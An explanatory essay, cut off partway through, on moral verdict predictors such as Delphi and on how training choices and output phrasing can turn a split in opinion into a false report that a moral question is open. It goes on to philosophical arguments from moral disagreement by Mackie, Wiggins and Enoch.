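# When a Moral Verdict Predictor Mistakes Divided Opinion for an Open Question

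## Moral verdict predictors and the meanings of an open question

A moral verdict predictor is a machine-learning model trained to predict the moral judgment a given group of people would make. A user describes an act or practice, and the model returns the group's likely verdict, often in two or three words, such as "it's rude", "it's okay" or "it's wrong". Researchers build these models to study moral opinion on a large scale and to steer other AI systems away from harmful text.

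A moral verdict predictor's answer depends on whose opinions it was trained on. For example, two predictors might answer "Is it wrong to own slaves?" differently if one was trained on British opinion from about 1790, when the country was arguing over the slave trade, and the other on British opinion today. Suppose that 45 in every 100 people in the older sample call slave-owning wrong, compared with 99 in every 100 today (the numbers are invented). A verdict's label share is the fraction of the people asked who give that verdict. A split is a division of opinion in which neither side is a negligible minority, as in the older sample.

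Asked about slavery, today's predictor outputs "it's wrong". The 1790 predictor, if its designers trained it to flag splits, outputs something like "this is an open question". Both may correctly predict what each group would say. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the older output that in 1790 there was no truth about whether owning people was wrong, or none that anyone could have found. A label share of 45% does not establish either conclusion. Readers can make the same mistake about present disagreements. Some of these may be open in a way that slavery was not, however, so a designer would also be wrong to assume that every split is like the one over slavery.

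The 1790 predictor is a thought experiment, but researchers already train language models on old text alone. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several whose training text stops at dates between 1875 and 1930. Yang (2024) used nine centuries of text and 18 historical language models in *ProgressGym*, out of concern that AI systems that reinforce prevailing values could lock in mistaken moral beliefs. Such historical models absorb the prejudices of their period. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on Polish print from before 1918. Given a prompt about "the Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model produced the hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. That was a single sample from a prompt that named the topic, and a larger model given a neutral newspaper opening produced only a birth notice.

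Prompting a present-day model to answer as a Briton of 1790 would probably not be an adequate substitute. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that giving a contemporary model examples of period prose did not make it write in period style, and tentatively concluded that reliable simulation may require pretraining on period text. Even that might not be enough because, as *Chronologic* (2026) cautions, a model of a period's texts may not be a model of the minds that wrote them. On slavery, the gap between published texts and what people of the period thought would be wide, because few enslaved people had any part in what British printers published.

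### How Delphi produces a verdict

Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, is a real example of a moral verdict predictor. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues described its design in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They started with UNICORN, a language model with 11 billion parameters that some of the team had earlier helped train on common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday situations, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States.

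The 1.7 million figure overstates how many separate decisions people made. The team pooled four existing datasets and multiplied the entries by rewording them. For instance, they negated the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to get "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and trained the model to agree with the first and disagree with the second. They also turned statements into questions and added background circumstances to bare actions.

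Delphi takes a query and returns a class and a short phrase. If the query is a statement, such as "women cannot be scientists", the class is agreement or disagreement, and the phrase might be "no, women can". If the query describes an act, the class is positive, negative or discretionary (a neutral label for acts that are up to the individual). Small changes in context can reverse the output. Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

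Jiang and colleagues give Delphi's accuracy as 92.8% on examples held out from training, against 79.5% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model that they had not trained on the Norm Bank. They describe this as agreement with the crowdworkers' labels, but the procedure was a little looser. Three crowdworkers judged whether each of 1,000 sampled outputs was plausible, and the majority decided. *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, a longer account by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), reports a finer test, which scored the classes for acts automatically. Delphi was right 93.5% of the time when "positive" and "discretionary" were merged, and 80.4% of the time when all three classes were kept apart. About two thirds of its errors on the three-way test were therefore confusions between "this is good" and "this is up to you". These confusions matter here because only the "discretionary" class resembles a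 report that a question is open.

Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive, meaning that its outputs represent facts about opinion, such as "people think abandoning babies is bad", and don't claim that abandoning babies is bad. They compare it to the World Values Survey, which has collected moral views from many countries since 1981 without endorsing them, and they state that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. The comparison is fair to what the team intended, but Delphi's output differs in form from a survey's. A survey table names the people asked and gives the percentages, whereas Delphi outputs only "it's wrong", without the group or the count. The team acknowledge the risk that people will treat such a system as a moral authority.

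The project departed from pure description when the team tested Delphi for social bias by measuring its outputs against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They note in a footnote that the Declaration prohibits slavery and so excludes the opinions of people who support it. They accepted that exclusion, and so at this one point let a standard from outside the sample overrule whatever the sample might have held.

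The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the work from ETHICS, a benchmark for predicting ordinary moral judgments, through Delphi to the general-purpose language models that researchers now use for the task. These models need no special training on moral labels, since a user can describe a case and ask for a verdict. On the dilemmas of the Moral Machine, a very large study of whom people would want a self-driving car to spare, the bigger models come close to the aggregate human preferences. But they express those preferences almost deterministically, while human answers are graded, so a preference that 60 people in 100 hold may appear nearly unanimous. Their verdicts also shift with the language of the prompt.

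It is unclear whether more capable models predict opinion better. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which larger models matched human moral and political values more closely, and other work in which the models' answers varied too little. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) compared many models with a nationally representative human baseline and found that more capable models differed from it more. But he measured the models' own value judgments, and a model whose answers depart from public opinion might still predict that opinion well when asked.

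### Four things that "open" can mean

Someone who calls a moral question open may mean that people disagree about it, that nobody yet knows the answer, that it has no single correct answer, or that several courses of action are permissible. In ordinary speech people don't distinguish these meanings, and neither does a predictor that uses one label for all four.

Disagreement is a fact about a particular group at a particular time. The hypothetical London sample of 1790 disagreed about slave-owning, and today's sample does not. A poll taken on the Caribbean plantations in 1790 would have produced a third distribution of answers.

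The answer to a moral question can be unknown even when opinion is not divided. Whether it is wrong to boil a lobster alive depends at least partly on whether lobsters feel pain, so a person who doesn't know whether they do may be unable to settle the moral question, even if it has a true answer. A roomful of cooks who had never thought about it might still all agree that boiling lobsters alive is not wrong.

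Other questions are indeterminate, meaning that they have no single correct answer and would stay unanswered however much anyone learned. One example is the birthday on which it stops being wrong to leave a child alone in the house for an evening. Four is too young and seventeen is not, but it is hard to believe that the facts about children determine one exact birthday in between. A legislature can still set an age by law, and the public may come to agree on it, without anyone having discovered that it would have been wrong to leave the child alone a day earlier.

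Suppose a person with money to give away hesitates between a hospital and a school. Her choice is open, but the moral question about it has an answer, which is that either gift is permissible. Delphi's "discretionary" class covers this kind of case. The team's example is eating apples, which is fine to do and carries no strong moral weight. Delphi has no class for "people disagree", "nobody knows" or "there is no single answer".

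It helps to use a separate term for each meaning. "Split" can describe divided opinion, and "permissible" can describe acts that a person may do or leave undone. Writers can then reserve "open question" for questions whose answers are unknown or indeterminate, and specify which they mean.

A survey measures only how opinion is split. Suppose that 50 people in 100 call some act wrong. The answer might be well established, with half the sample having money at stake in denying it. The decisive facts might be missing, or there might be no uniquely correct verdict. The act might also be permissible, with half the sample having mistaken their distaste for a duty. All four situations could produce the same label shares, so the shares alone cannot show which one obtains. Unanimous labels are no more informative about this, as the example of the cooks and the lobster shows.

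A pollster could also ask respondents whether the question has a correct answer. The replies would be useful, but they would still be label shares, this time for opinions about whether the question is open, and those opinions can be wrong too. Likewise, crowdworkers who label an act discretionary are giving their opinion that it is permissible, and they may be mistaken.

Divided opinion can still be evidence. When doctors disagree about a treatment, a patient has some reason to doubt that anyone knows whether it works, and moral disagreement may sometimes justify the same doubt. But this inference relies on premises about how the doctors formed their opinions, which a count of those opinions does not provide.

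### False balance and the premature verdict

False balance means presenting two sides as equally supported when the reasons or the evidence favour one. The 1790 predictor makes this error if it outputs "this is an open question" and the arguments against slavery were already better. A premature verdict is the opposite error, reporting an open question as settled. A predictor trained on the cooks' judgments would make this error if it outputted "it's okay" for the lobster when nobody had found out what lobsters feel.

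High accuracy prevents neither error, because both predictors could match their samples perfectly and still reproduce the division or confidence in them. A blanket policy doesn't prevent both errors either. A model that always gives the majority verdict will issue premature verdicts on open questions, and a model that treats every split as an open question will produce false balance where one side has the better case. The statement "45 in 100 of the people asked call this wrong" avoids both errors because it contains no claim about which side the reasons favour, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know whether slavery is wrong.

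### What it means for a moral question to have an answer

Both errors presuppose that moral questions can have answers, and philosophers disagree about what that involves. Moral realists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines them, hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of these claims are true, so "slavery is wrong" can be true in the way that "the cat is black" can be. Relativists hold that a moral question has an answer only by the standards of some society or person, so people with different standards can give opposite answers without either being mistaken. Expressivists, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes as non-cognitivists, think that someone who calls slavery wrong is voicing an attitude or taking a stand rather than reporting a fact. On their view, saying that the question has an answer is also taking a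 stand, which an expressivist can do with complete conviction. Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims purport to report facts, but they believe that no such claim is true because the facts don't exist, so the question of whether slavery is wrong doesn't have the kind of answer its asker wanted.

A poll does not settle the matter on any of these views. Relativism comes closest, but a society's standards can differ from what its members say in a poll, as when people who profess that everyone has a right to liberty still defend slavery. For error theorists, "slavery is wrong" is no truer with 99% support than with 45%. They can still object to false balance about the ordinary facts used in moral arguments, such as how enslaved people lived and died.

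Jiang and colleagues don't choose between realism and its rivals. They suggest that an anti-realist could regard pooled judgments as the raw material from which people construct a morality. A realist could treat them like guesses at the number of marbles in a jar, where the average of many guesses tends to be closer to the truth than a single guess. This comparison works only if the guessers err in different directions, and Jiang and colleagues warn that crowdsourced judgments carry shared prejudices. People who profit from slavery, or who grew up taking it for granted, are likely to make the same error, and polling more of them would only measure that error more precisely.

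## How divided judgments become a report that a question is open

To build a moral verdict predictor, designers choose whom to ask, describe a case to them, combine their answers into a label, train a model on the labels, and convert the model's numerical output into a phrase. This process can hide disagreement among the people asked. It can also turn that disagreement into a claim that the question is open, even though none of them said so.

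### Whom designers ask and what they describe

Many of the judgments that researchers use come from one Reddit forum, r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected 32,766 of these anecdotes with 626,714 votes. Voters could blame the poster, the other party, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. Half of the anecdotes had eight votes or fewer.

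For a second dataset, Lourie and colleagues paid crowdworkers to pick the less ethical of two actions. In one pair, all five workers picked telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library over putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Workers could not answer that two actions were equally bad, so two equally bad actions might split the workers evenly even though none of them held a firm view. The team also vetted workers with software that rates people as more reliable the more they agree with each other. This catches workers who click at random, but it could also exclude someone with an unusual and carefully considered moral outlook.

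How an act is described matters as much as who is asked to judge it. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, point to a phrase from the Delphi project, "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", in which the cheeseburger could be the weapon or the victim's lunch. Some of Delphi's cases are not clearly moral ones. For example, it outputs "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly unethical. Talat and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people resolved dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. A label share therefore describes how the people sampled responded to the wording they were given, and the same people might divide differently over the act itself.

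### Combining the answers

Suppose that 55 people in 100 call an act wrong and 45 do not. The simplest way to combine their answers is to take the majority's, so the label is "wrong", just as it would be if 99 had said so. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, give an example of the kind of division this hides. An early version of Delphi responded to "aborting a baby" with "it's murder", and a later version responded with "it's acceptable". Neither response indicated that people disagree. In a 2021 poll that the paper cites, 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it to be illegal in all or most. Legality and morality are different questions, but the poll still shows a clear division.

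The Reddit forum combines votes even more crudely. After 18 hours, its software makes the most upvoted comment's verdict official. In *Are You the A-hole?*, Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026) instead weighted comments by the quality of their reasoning. For 600 sharply divided threads, they used a language model, GPT-5.1, to extract what each comment claimed about harm, intent, empathy and apology, and to score how well it argued. A constraint solver then looked for the set of claims that best fitted the comments, giving well-argued comments more weight. The resulting verdicts differed from the most upvoted comment's in 62% of threads and tended to be stricter. Independent human evaluators agreed with the system 86% of the time. The 62% figure shows how much a verdict on a divided case can depend on the rule for combining answers. It is weaker evidence that the new verdicts are better, because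 the team built moral views into their rule, such as the view that an apology cannot undo intentional harm.

Designers can also avoid splits by leaving divided cases out. Talat and colleagues describe ETHICS, one of the datasets behind Delphi, as a collection of "clear cut" scenarios. A model trained only on such cases has no examples of a split to learn from. Filtering can also inflate a model's test results. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) criticises a comparison that found language models better than people at recognising moral values in text, because the comparison used strict majority voting, which kept only the less ambiguous passages.

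The remaining option is to keep the whole distribution, 55 to 45, and train the model to predict it. This is the most faithful design and the one that allows a predictor to report a question as open.

### What the training loss rewards

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly its outputs fit the labels. The usual choice for this kind of task is cross-entropy. Let q be the share of annotators who say "wrong", and let p be the probability that the model assigns to "wrong". The loss is −log p for each annotator who said "wrong" and −log(1 − p) for each one who did not, so the expected loss is

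L(p) = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)].

To find the lowest point, differentiate with respect to p:

L′(p) = −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q) / [p(1 − p)].

The denominator is positive for any p between 0 and 1, so the slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The loss therefore has a single minimum at p = q, which means a well-trained model outputs the label share.

With the 55 to 45 split and natural logarithms, the loss is 0.688 at p = 0.55, 1.094 at p = 0.9 and 2.078 at p = 0.99. Suppose the act is wrong and the arguments justify a credence of 0.99 that it is. A model that output 0.99 would still have three times the loss of one that output 0.55, and training would push its output down towards 0.55. The formula has no term for whether the act is wrong, so the act's wrongness can affect the output only by affecting what the annotators say.

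Talat and colleagues also conclude that such a model can at best give the answers one would get by polling the people who supplied its data, at the time they supplied it. Lourie and colleagues define a perfect predictor as one that outputs the exact probability that a random annotator would give each answer.

The best output depends on the loss and the labels. If designers replace the 100 answers with the majority's verdict, q becomes 1 for this case and the best output is p = 1. If they keep all the answers but penalise the absolute difference between p and each label, the expected loss is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. At q = 0.55 that equals 0.55 − 0.1p, which is also lowest at p = 1. Penalising the squared difference makes p = q the best output again. Designers can make a model output either the split or the majority's verdict, but none of these choices makes it output the credence that the act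 is wrong.

Real models fall short of the ideal because most cases appear in the data only once, so a model has to generalise from similar ones. Lourie and colleagues point out that an output of 0.5 could then mean either a confident prediction that half of people would choose the label or even odds that everybody would. To separate these, they changed the model's last layer so that it outputs a distribution over the possible shares of people choosing each label. A narrow peak around 0.5 means that the model confidently predicts a split, and a wide spread means that it can't predict what people would say.

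The change helped only a little. On the Reddit anecdotes, it reduced the cross-entropy of the language model RoBERTa from 1.043 to 1.027, and so did training on full distributions instead of majority votes. Lourie and colleagues estimated that a perfect predictor would score 0.735. Even a perfect predictor would be certain only about how opinion divides, and one can be certain that 55 people in 100 would call an act wrong while having any degree of confidence that it is wrong.

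### From a number to a phrase

Most users want words rather than a number, so suppose a designer adds a rule. The predictor outputs "it's wrong" if p is above 60%, "it's not wrong" if p is below 40%, and "contested" if p is in between. It then outputs "contested" both for the act with the 55 to 45 split and for slave-owning in the invented London sample of 1790, where p is 45%.

Up to this point the output is true, since "contested" describes opinion and opinion is divided. The error occurs when the designer replaces "contested" with "this is an open question", or when a reader takes the first to mean the second. The number is still 0.55, but the output now seems to mean that nobody knows the answer or that there isn't one. No annotator said either, and the training did not test whether either was true.

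The boundaries of the band are also arbitrary. If the share calling an act wrong rises from 59% to 61%, the output changes from "contested" to "it's wrong." *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) generally treated a question as lacking consensus if no more than 70% of annotators chose the same answer. A 65 to 35 split lacks consensus under that rule but is settled under the 40% to 60% rule.

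Small samples add noise. With eight votes, the typical number for an anecdote in *Scruples*, only a four-to-four tie puts the share of "wrong" votes between 40% and 60%. If 55% of a large population would say "wrong", eight people drawn from it at random will tie only about 26% of the time, so a designer who applied the rule directly to the votes would usually miss the split. With 100 votes, the rule would detect the split about 86% of the time.

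### Five ways to reach the same split

Suppose 100 people judge the sentence "A landlord evicts a family in January", and 55 of them say the eviction is wrong. The table gives five invented explanations for this split.

| Source of the split | How the answers come to 55 against 45 | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Careless answers | 90 people click at random and half of them hit "wrong"; the 10 who read the sentence all say "wrong" | Asking the same people again |
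| Ambiguous description | 55 assume that the family paid its rent, and 45 assume that it refused to | Adding the missing detail |
| Factual disagreement | 55 expect the family to end up on the street, and 45 expect the city to rehouse it; all agree that putting it on the street would be wrong | Asking about the facts separately |
| Conflict between groups | 45 of 50 tenants say "wrong", and so do 10 of 50 landlords | Recording who gave each answer |
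| Conflict of values | All agree on the facts; 55 put a family's need for shelter first, and 45 put the owner's rights first | Asking for reasons |

A model trained on any of these samples minimizes its loss by outputting 0.55, because the loss depends on the answers only through q. The wording of a case may offer hints, for instance when a description obviously leaves something out, but the share doesn't contain that information.

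A helpful system would respond differently to each sample. If people answered carelessly, a better survey is needed. If the description is ambiguous, the system should ask the user whether the family had paid its rent. If people disagree about the facts, it could answer that the eviction is wrong if the family has nowhere to go. None of these three samples shows any sign of a moral dispute, so telling the user "this is an open question" would be misleading.

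In the other two accounts, people do disagree about what is right, but their disagreement doesn't show that the question has no answer. Landlords' answers might reflect their financial interest, or landlords might know something about unpaid rent that tenants overlook. Modelling the two groups separately would reveal how their answers differ, but not which group is right. In practice the causes also mix. Ten careless workers in 100 could easily add to a split that began with an ambiguous sentence, though it would be surprising if 90 clicked at random.

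Verdict labels omit people's reasons, even when people agree on the verdict. Machidon and Centa Strahovnik (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected verdicts and reasons from people and language models on 500 items derived from ETHICS. The models often matched the majority verdict but weighed considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping differently from people. If people can reach the same verdict for different reasons, a 55 to 45 split may contain more than two positions, and some people on opposite sides may reason more alike than people on the same side.

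### The objection to averaging

Talat and colleagues argue that moral judgments should not be averaged. They contrast them with guesses of an ox's weight in a contest, where the mean guess was very close to the true weight and anyone could check it with a scale. Moral questions, they say, have no single answer that can be verified this way, so treating them like the weight of an ox is a category error. They add that averages tend to reflect the status quo. Anti-Roma views are common in Europe, and in some areas most people hold them. Talat and colleagues still consider discrimination against Roma people unethical, and warn that a model trained on crowd judgments could inherit those views. They also cite the justification of slavery in the nineteenth century. They argue that such views change through debate and dissent, and that a model that simply issues verdicts leaves no room for either.

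The objection makes two separate claims, that moral questions have no verifiable answer as the question of an ox's weight does, and that a majority can be wrong. The second is enough to defeat the assumption that the average view is correct, and moral realists can accept it without accepting the first. The objection is strongest against majority labels, since a predictor that reports the full distribution of judgments does not treat the majority as correct.

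Fraser and colleagues doubt that the full distribution of annotators' judgments would tell a machine how to act, for example if 70% think an action right and 30% think it wrong. They mention the Moral Machine study, in which most participants preferred that a self-driving car hit overweight people rather than athletes. Few engineers would want to build that preference into a car.

Much of the difficulty arises because 0.3 is a label share, the proportion of people who object to an action, and not a credence that the action is wrong. A designer could work with a credence, since a 30% chance of doing something terrible is a good reason to hold back when little would be lost by it. But the same label share could occur when the action is almost certainly fine and 30 people in 100 are misinformed about it, or when it is almost certainly wrong and 70 in 100 benefit from it.

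Lourie and colleagues defend descriptive models by separating the task of deciding which norms to build into a system, which they leave to people, from the task of anticipating the norms of the communities where the system operates. The 70 to 30 split is useful for the second task. A program that helps someone draft a speech could warn that three listeners in ten are likely to object to a joke, without determining whether they would be right. They also caution that one community's norms may not suit another and that nobody should deploy such models without careful evaluation.

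Talat and colleagues reject this descriptive defence because they hold that providing a moral judgment is normative whatever its maker intends. That seems right about a bare "it's wrong" but too strong about "30 in 100 of the people asked object". The defence therefore applies to a predictor only as long as its output reports what a specified group of people think. "This is an open question" does not report that, even though it sounds more modest than a verdict.

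### How well language models reproduce a split

Developers train general-purpose language models on large amounts of text and then, usually, on people's preferences between answers. The derivation above does not guarantee that these models' verdicts will match label shares, and in tests they often haven't.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared model verdicts with 51,776 human judgments on 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole. A language model first reworded the dilemmas so that the models under test would be less likely to recognise them. Each model was then asked for a verdict as many times as there were human judgments, and the study compared the proportions that were "acceptable". The models came close to the human proportions when people largely agreed. On dilemmas that divided people almost evenly, the GPT models missed by an average of 34 percentage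 points, enough to turn a 55% share into 89% or 21%. The models frequently settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

A model of this kind would tend towards premature verdicts. However, the prompt told the models to act as impartial moral evaluators and give their own verdict. It did not ask them to predict how people would divide, and a model might do better at that. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025. The team also kept only the votes that blamed or cleared the author, which excluded commenters who wanted more information.

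Russo and colleagues narrowed the gap by giving the models sets of values, such as autonomy or compassion, in proportion to how often human commenters had invoked them on similar topics. The average gap fell to 8 points, from 22 for the best of the other methods, and on the most divided dilemmas it fell from 31 to 5. Because the values came from comments in the same dataset, it is unclear how well the method would work for a different community. Matching the split more closely also would not help a model identify what caused it.

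An older survey suggests that later training may be part of the reason models take sides. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) reports a May 2023 test of 28 models on about 1,400 two-option scenarios. On the ambiguous half, most models chose each option about half the time. A few large commercial models had firm preferences that resembled one another's, which Shi and Scherrer tentatively attribute to training on human preferences. They also varied the phrasing and reversed the order of the options, a sensible precaution because a model that always picks the first option will appear evenly divided once both orders are counted, much as a sample of careless annotators would.

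### Even-handed answers and one-sided judges

Whether a model reports a question as open also depends on the role it is given. Radharapu and colleagues drew on ten datasets to assemble about 900 questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas, political controversies, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems. They tested five models in three roles. As answer generators, the models could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable. As judges, they either chose between two short answers defending opposite sides or scored each answer separately from 0 to 10. As debaters, two copies of a model argued for three rounds, and a third copy picked the winner or declared a tie. The study counted "debatable", ties and equal scores as neutral.

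The table shows how often each model was neutral on 100 evenly divided anecdotes from *Scruples*, in per cent.

| Model | Generating an answer | Choosing between two answers | Scoring answers separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.0 | 26.3 | 85.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 10.7 | 37.7 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0 | 0.7 | 32.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.5 | 0.7 | 32.3 | 59.5 |
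| Mistral 7B | 99.0 | 26.7 | 40.3 | 25.5 |

All five models were much less neutral when they had to choose between two answers. The results for separate scoring were mixed, and the smaller Llama model became more neutral after a debate. The drop was steeper on political controversies. GPT-4o was neutral 94% of the time when generating answers and 18% when choosing between them, and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 90% to about 1%. These models are from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. But the pattern matters because developers use models as judges to produce training feedback for other models, and a judge that usually favors one side of a divided question could train the next model to favor it too.

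The generated answers were even-handed partly because the prompt allowed GPT-4o to call a matter debatable. When Radharapu and colleagues removed that option, the share of neutral answers to the *Scruples* anecdotes dropped from 73% to 21%. A judge's choice between answers is also not quite a moral verdict, since the prompt asked about qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and one answer may have been better written. Ties can be just as hard to interpret. When the researchers replaced the two written answers with "yes" and "no", GPT-4o gave both sides equal scores on 97% of the anecdotes, because it gave nearly all the one-word replies the same very low score.

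The benchmark treats neutrality as the desired response, which is doubtful for some of its questions, such as "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?" People disagree about this, but the historical evidence does not support the two answers equally, so a model that calls the matter debatable would be rated neutral for what may be false balance. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that people might dispute this question's place in the benchmark, and they concede that disagreement alone is not a sufficient reason for a model to give a neutral answer.

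## Whether disagreement shows that a moral question has no answer

People often infer from disagreement about a moral question that it has no right answer. The ancient Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus observed that people disagree about what is good and bad, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. A moral verdict predictor that outputs "there is no single answer" when opinion is divided relies on the same inference, so its designers need to know whether any version of the argument works.

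### The missing premise

The simplest version is more common in classrooms than in serious philosophical writing, according to Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* He illustrates it with slavery:

1. The ancient Greeks believed that slavery is permissible.
2. We believe that it is impermissible.
3. Therefore, there is no objective truth about whether slavery is permissible.

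Both premises could be true and the conclusion false, because the Greeks who approved of slavery could have been mistaken. It follows only that there is no truth about slavery that everyone has accepted. The conclusion requires a further premise, that neither the Greeks nor we are mistaken. Extending the argument to every moral question requires the premise that no society is ever mistaken about morality. Someone who already rejects objective moral truth might accept that premise, but it gives nobody else a reason to reject such truth.

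A designer who takes a 55 to 45 split in the labels to mean "there is no right answer" must also assume that neither side is mistaken, and the split doesn't support that assumption.

Enoch suspects that much of the popular appeal of inferring from disagreement that a moral question has no answer comes from a dislike of arrogance. Telling people from another culture that their deepest moral convictions are wrong may seem intolerant, but that is a reason not to say it rather than a reason not to believe it. Good manners might forbid a guest to contradict her host over dinner even if the host is wrong. Claiming that there is no right answer is also less modest than it sounds, because if it is indeterminate whether abortion is permissible, then campaigners who think it definitely permissible and those who think it definitely impermissible are all mistaken.

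### Mackie's argument from relativity

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie, an error theorist, gave a much better argument in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Folke Tersman analyses it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), which he revised in March 2026. In outline, Mackie argued as follows:

1. Moral codes vary between societies and between periods, and moral beliefs vary between groups and classes within a society.
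2. This variation does not by itself show that there are no objective values. Scientists disagree too, and nobody concludes that they have no facts to discover.
3. Scientists disagree because they speculate from inadequate evidence. Moral disagreement has a different explanation.
4. Moral codes might reflect people's ways of life, or they might express perceptions of objective values, most of them badly distorted. The first hypothesis explains the variation better.
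5. The variation therefore counts, to some extent, against the existence of objective values.

In the second step, Mackie himself admits that disagreement alone proves nothing. The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which he illustrated with monogamy. He thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than living that way because they approve of it.

Tersman objects that Mackie's "ways of life" explanation of moral disagreement is neutral on whether moral facts exist. Suppose a planter approves of slavery because he grew up on a plantation and lives off its profits. That explains his approval equally well whether slavery is wrong or there is no fact about whether it is. Tersman therefore separates two claims. The first is that the best explanation of moral disagreement implies that there are no moral facts. The second is that the best explanation does not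 imply that there are any. Mackie's explanation supports the second claim, which is much weaker.

The weaker claim could still cause trouble for realists as part of a larger theory. Gilbert Harman, another critic of realism, argued that we should not believe in moral facts unless we need them to explain something we observe. If ways of life explained why people agree, why they disagree and why they have moral opinions at all, we would not need moral facts to explain anything. But disagreement would then be only a small part of the evidence.

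A realist could also concede that moral opinions reflect ways of life but insist that moral facts exist anyway. Enoch, who is a realist, thinks this is a weak reply. If nobody's moral opinions track the facts, then the realist's own opinions don't either, and she has no hope of knowing the moral facts she believes in.

Even if Mackie's argument succeeded, it would not justify sorting moral questions by how much people disagree about them. Its conclusion is about all objective values, so it would apply to the wrongness of torturing children for fun as much as to the wrongness of abortion. A designer who wants to call only some questions indeterminate needs an argument that applies to individual questions.

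### Adding a premise about convergence

The philosopher David Wiggins supplied a premise that makes this possible. He proposed that whatever is true "will under favourable circumstances command convergence". Applied to abortion, the argument becomes:

1. If a moral claim is true, people in favourable circumstances would come to agree on it.
2. Even in favourable circumstances, people would not come to agree on whether abortion is wrong.
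3. Therefore, neither "abortion is wrong" nor "abortion is not wrong" is true.

The conclusion follows from the premises. But the second premise is about what people would think in favourable circumstances, and a survey records what they actually think. Opinion may be divided today because some people lack relevant facts, have something to gain or haven't thought about the question for long. The argument requires radical disagreement, which is moral disagreement that would survive full information, impartiality and careful reasoning.

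Many moral disagreements are probably not radical, and some are only apparent. If one society accepts polygamy and another rejects it, each may be judging only what is right in its own conditions, and both could be applying the same principle. Other disagreements may rest on different beliefs about non-moral facts or on self-interest, as in the invented dispute about the landlord's eviction.

Enoch doubts that getting the non-moral facts right would end every moral dispute. He thinks it very unlikely that a Nazi would come to support human rights after learning about the physiology of pain and the psychology of humiliation. That seems correct, but it does not make the Nazi's disagreement with everyone else radical, because he is still prejudiced. A radical disagreement would persist even if he lost his prejudices as well as his ignorance.

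The first premise, Wiggins's requirement of convergence on every truth, is also open to challenge. A realist could hold that some moral truths would not win agreement even in favourable circumstances, perhaps because the evidence for them will always be too weak. Most realists don't want to put all moral facts out of reach, a position that Russ Shafer-Landau, himself a realist, says would have "about zero appeal". But as Tersman points out, they may need to claim only that people can know some moral truths in favourable circumstances, which is much less demanding than Wiggins's premise. A single radical disagreement would then not show that the disputed question has no answer.

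### The evidence for radical disagreement

Researchers can't put people in ideal conditions to see whether they agree, so they look for actual disagreements that ignorance, bias and poor reasoning don't seem to explain. Richard Brandt's *Hopi Ethics* (1954) reported differences in basic moral attitudes between the Hopi and white Americans. Brandt thought that different non-moral beliefs could not explain these differences, a conclusion that Michele Moody-Adams later criticised.

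In a more widely discussed example, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued in 1996 that much of the American South has a culture of honour, in which a man must respond to insults with violence or lose his reputation. They traced it to settlers from herding societies. A reputation for violent revenge discourages thieves where the law is weak and animals are easy to steal, and the norm can outlast the conditions that produced it.

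Fitzpatrick (2014) summarises Nisbett and Cohen's evidence in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*. In surveys, white Southerners were significantly more likely than white Northerners to call a man's violent response to an insult "extremely justified". They were also more likely to disapprove of a man who didn't respond violently. Nisbett and Cohen then tested employers with fictitious job applicants. One applicant had been convicted of accidentally killing a man in a brawl, after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. The other had been convicted of stealing a car when his family desperately needed money. Southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than to the thief, while Northern employers treated the two alike.

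The philosophers John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich use these findings against the idea that moral opinions would converge in ideal conditions. They argue that neither group is irrational and that being quick to fight does not serve Southerners' economic interests. They also argue that the two groups don't seem to disagree about relevant facts, such as what counts as an insult.

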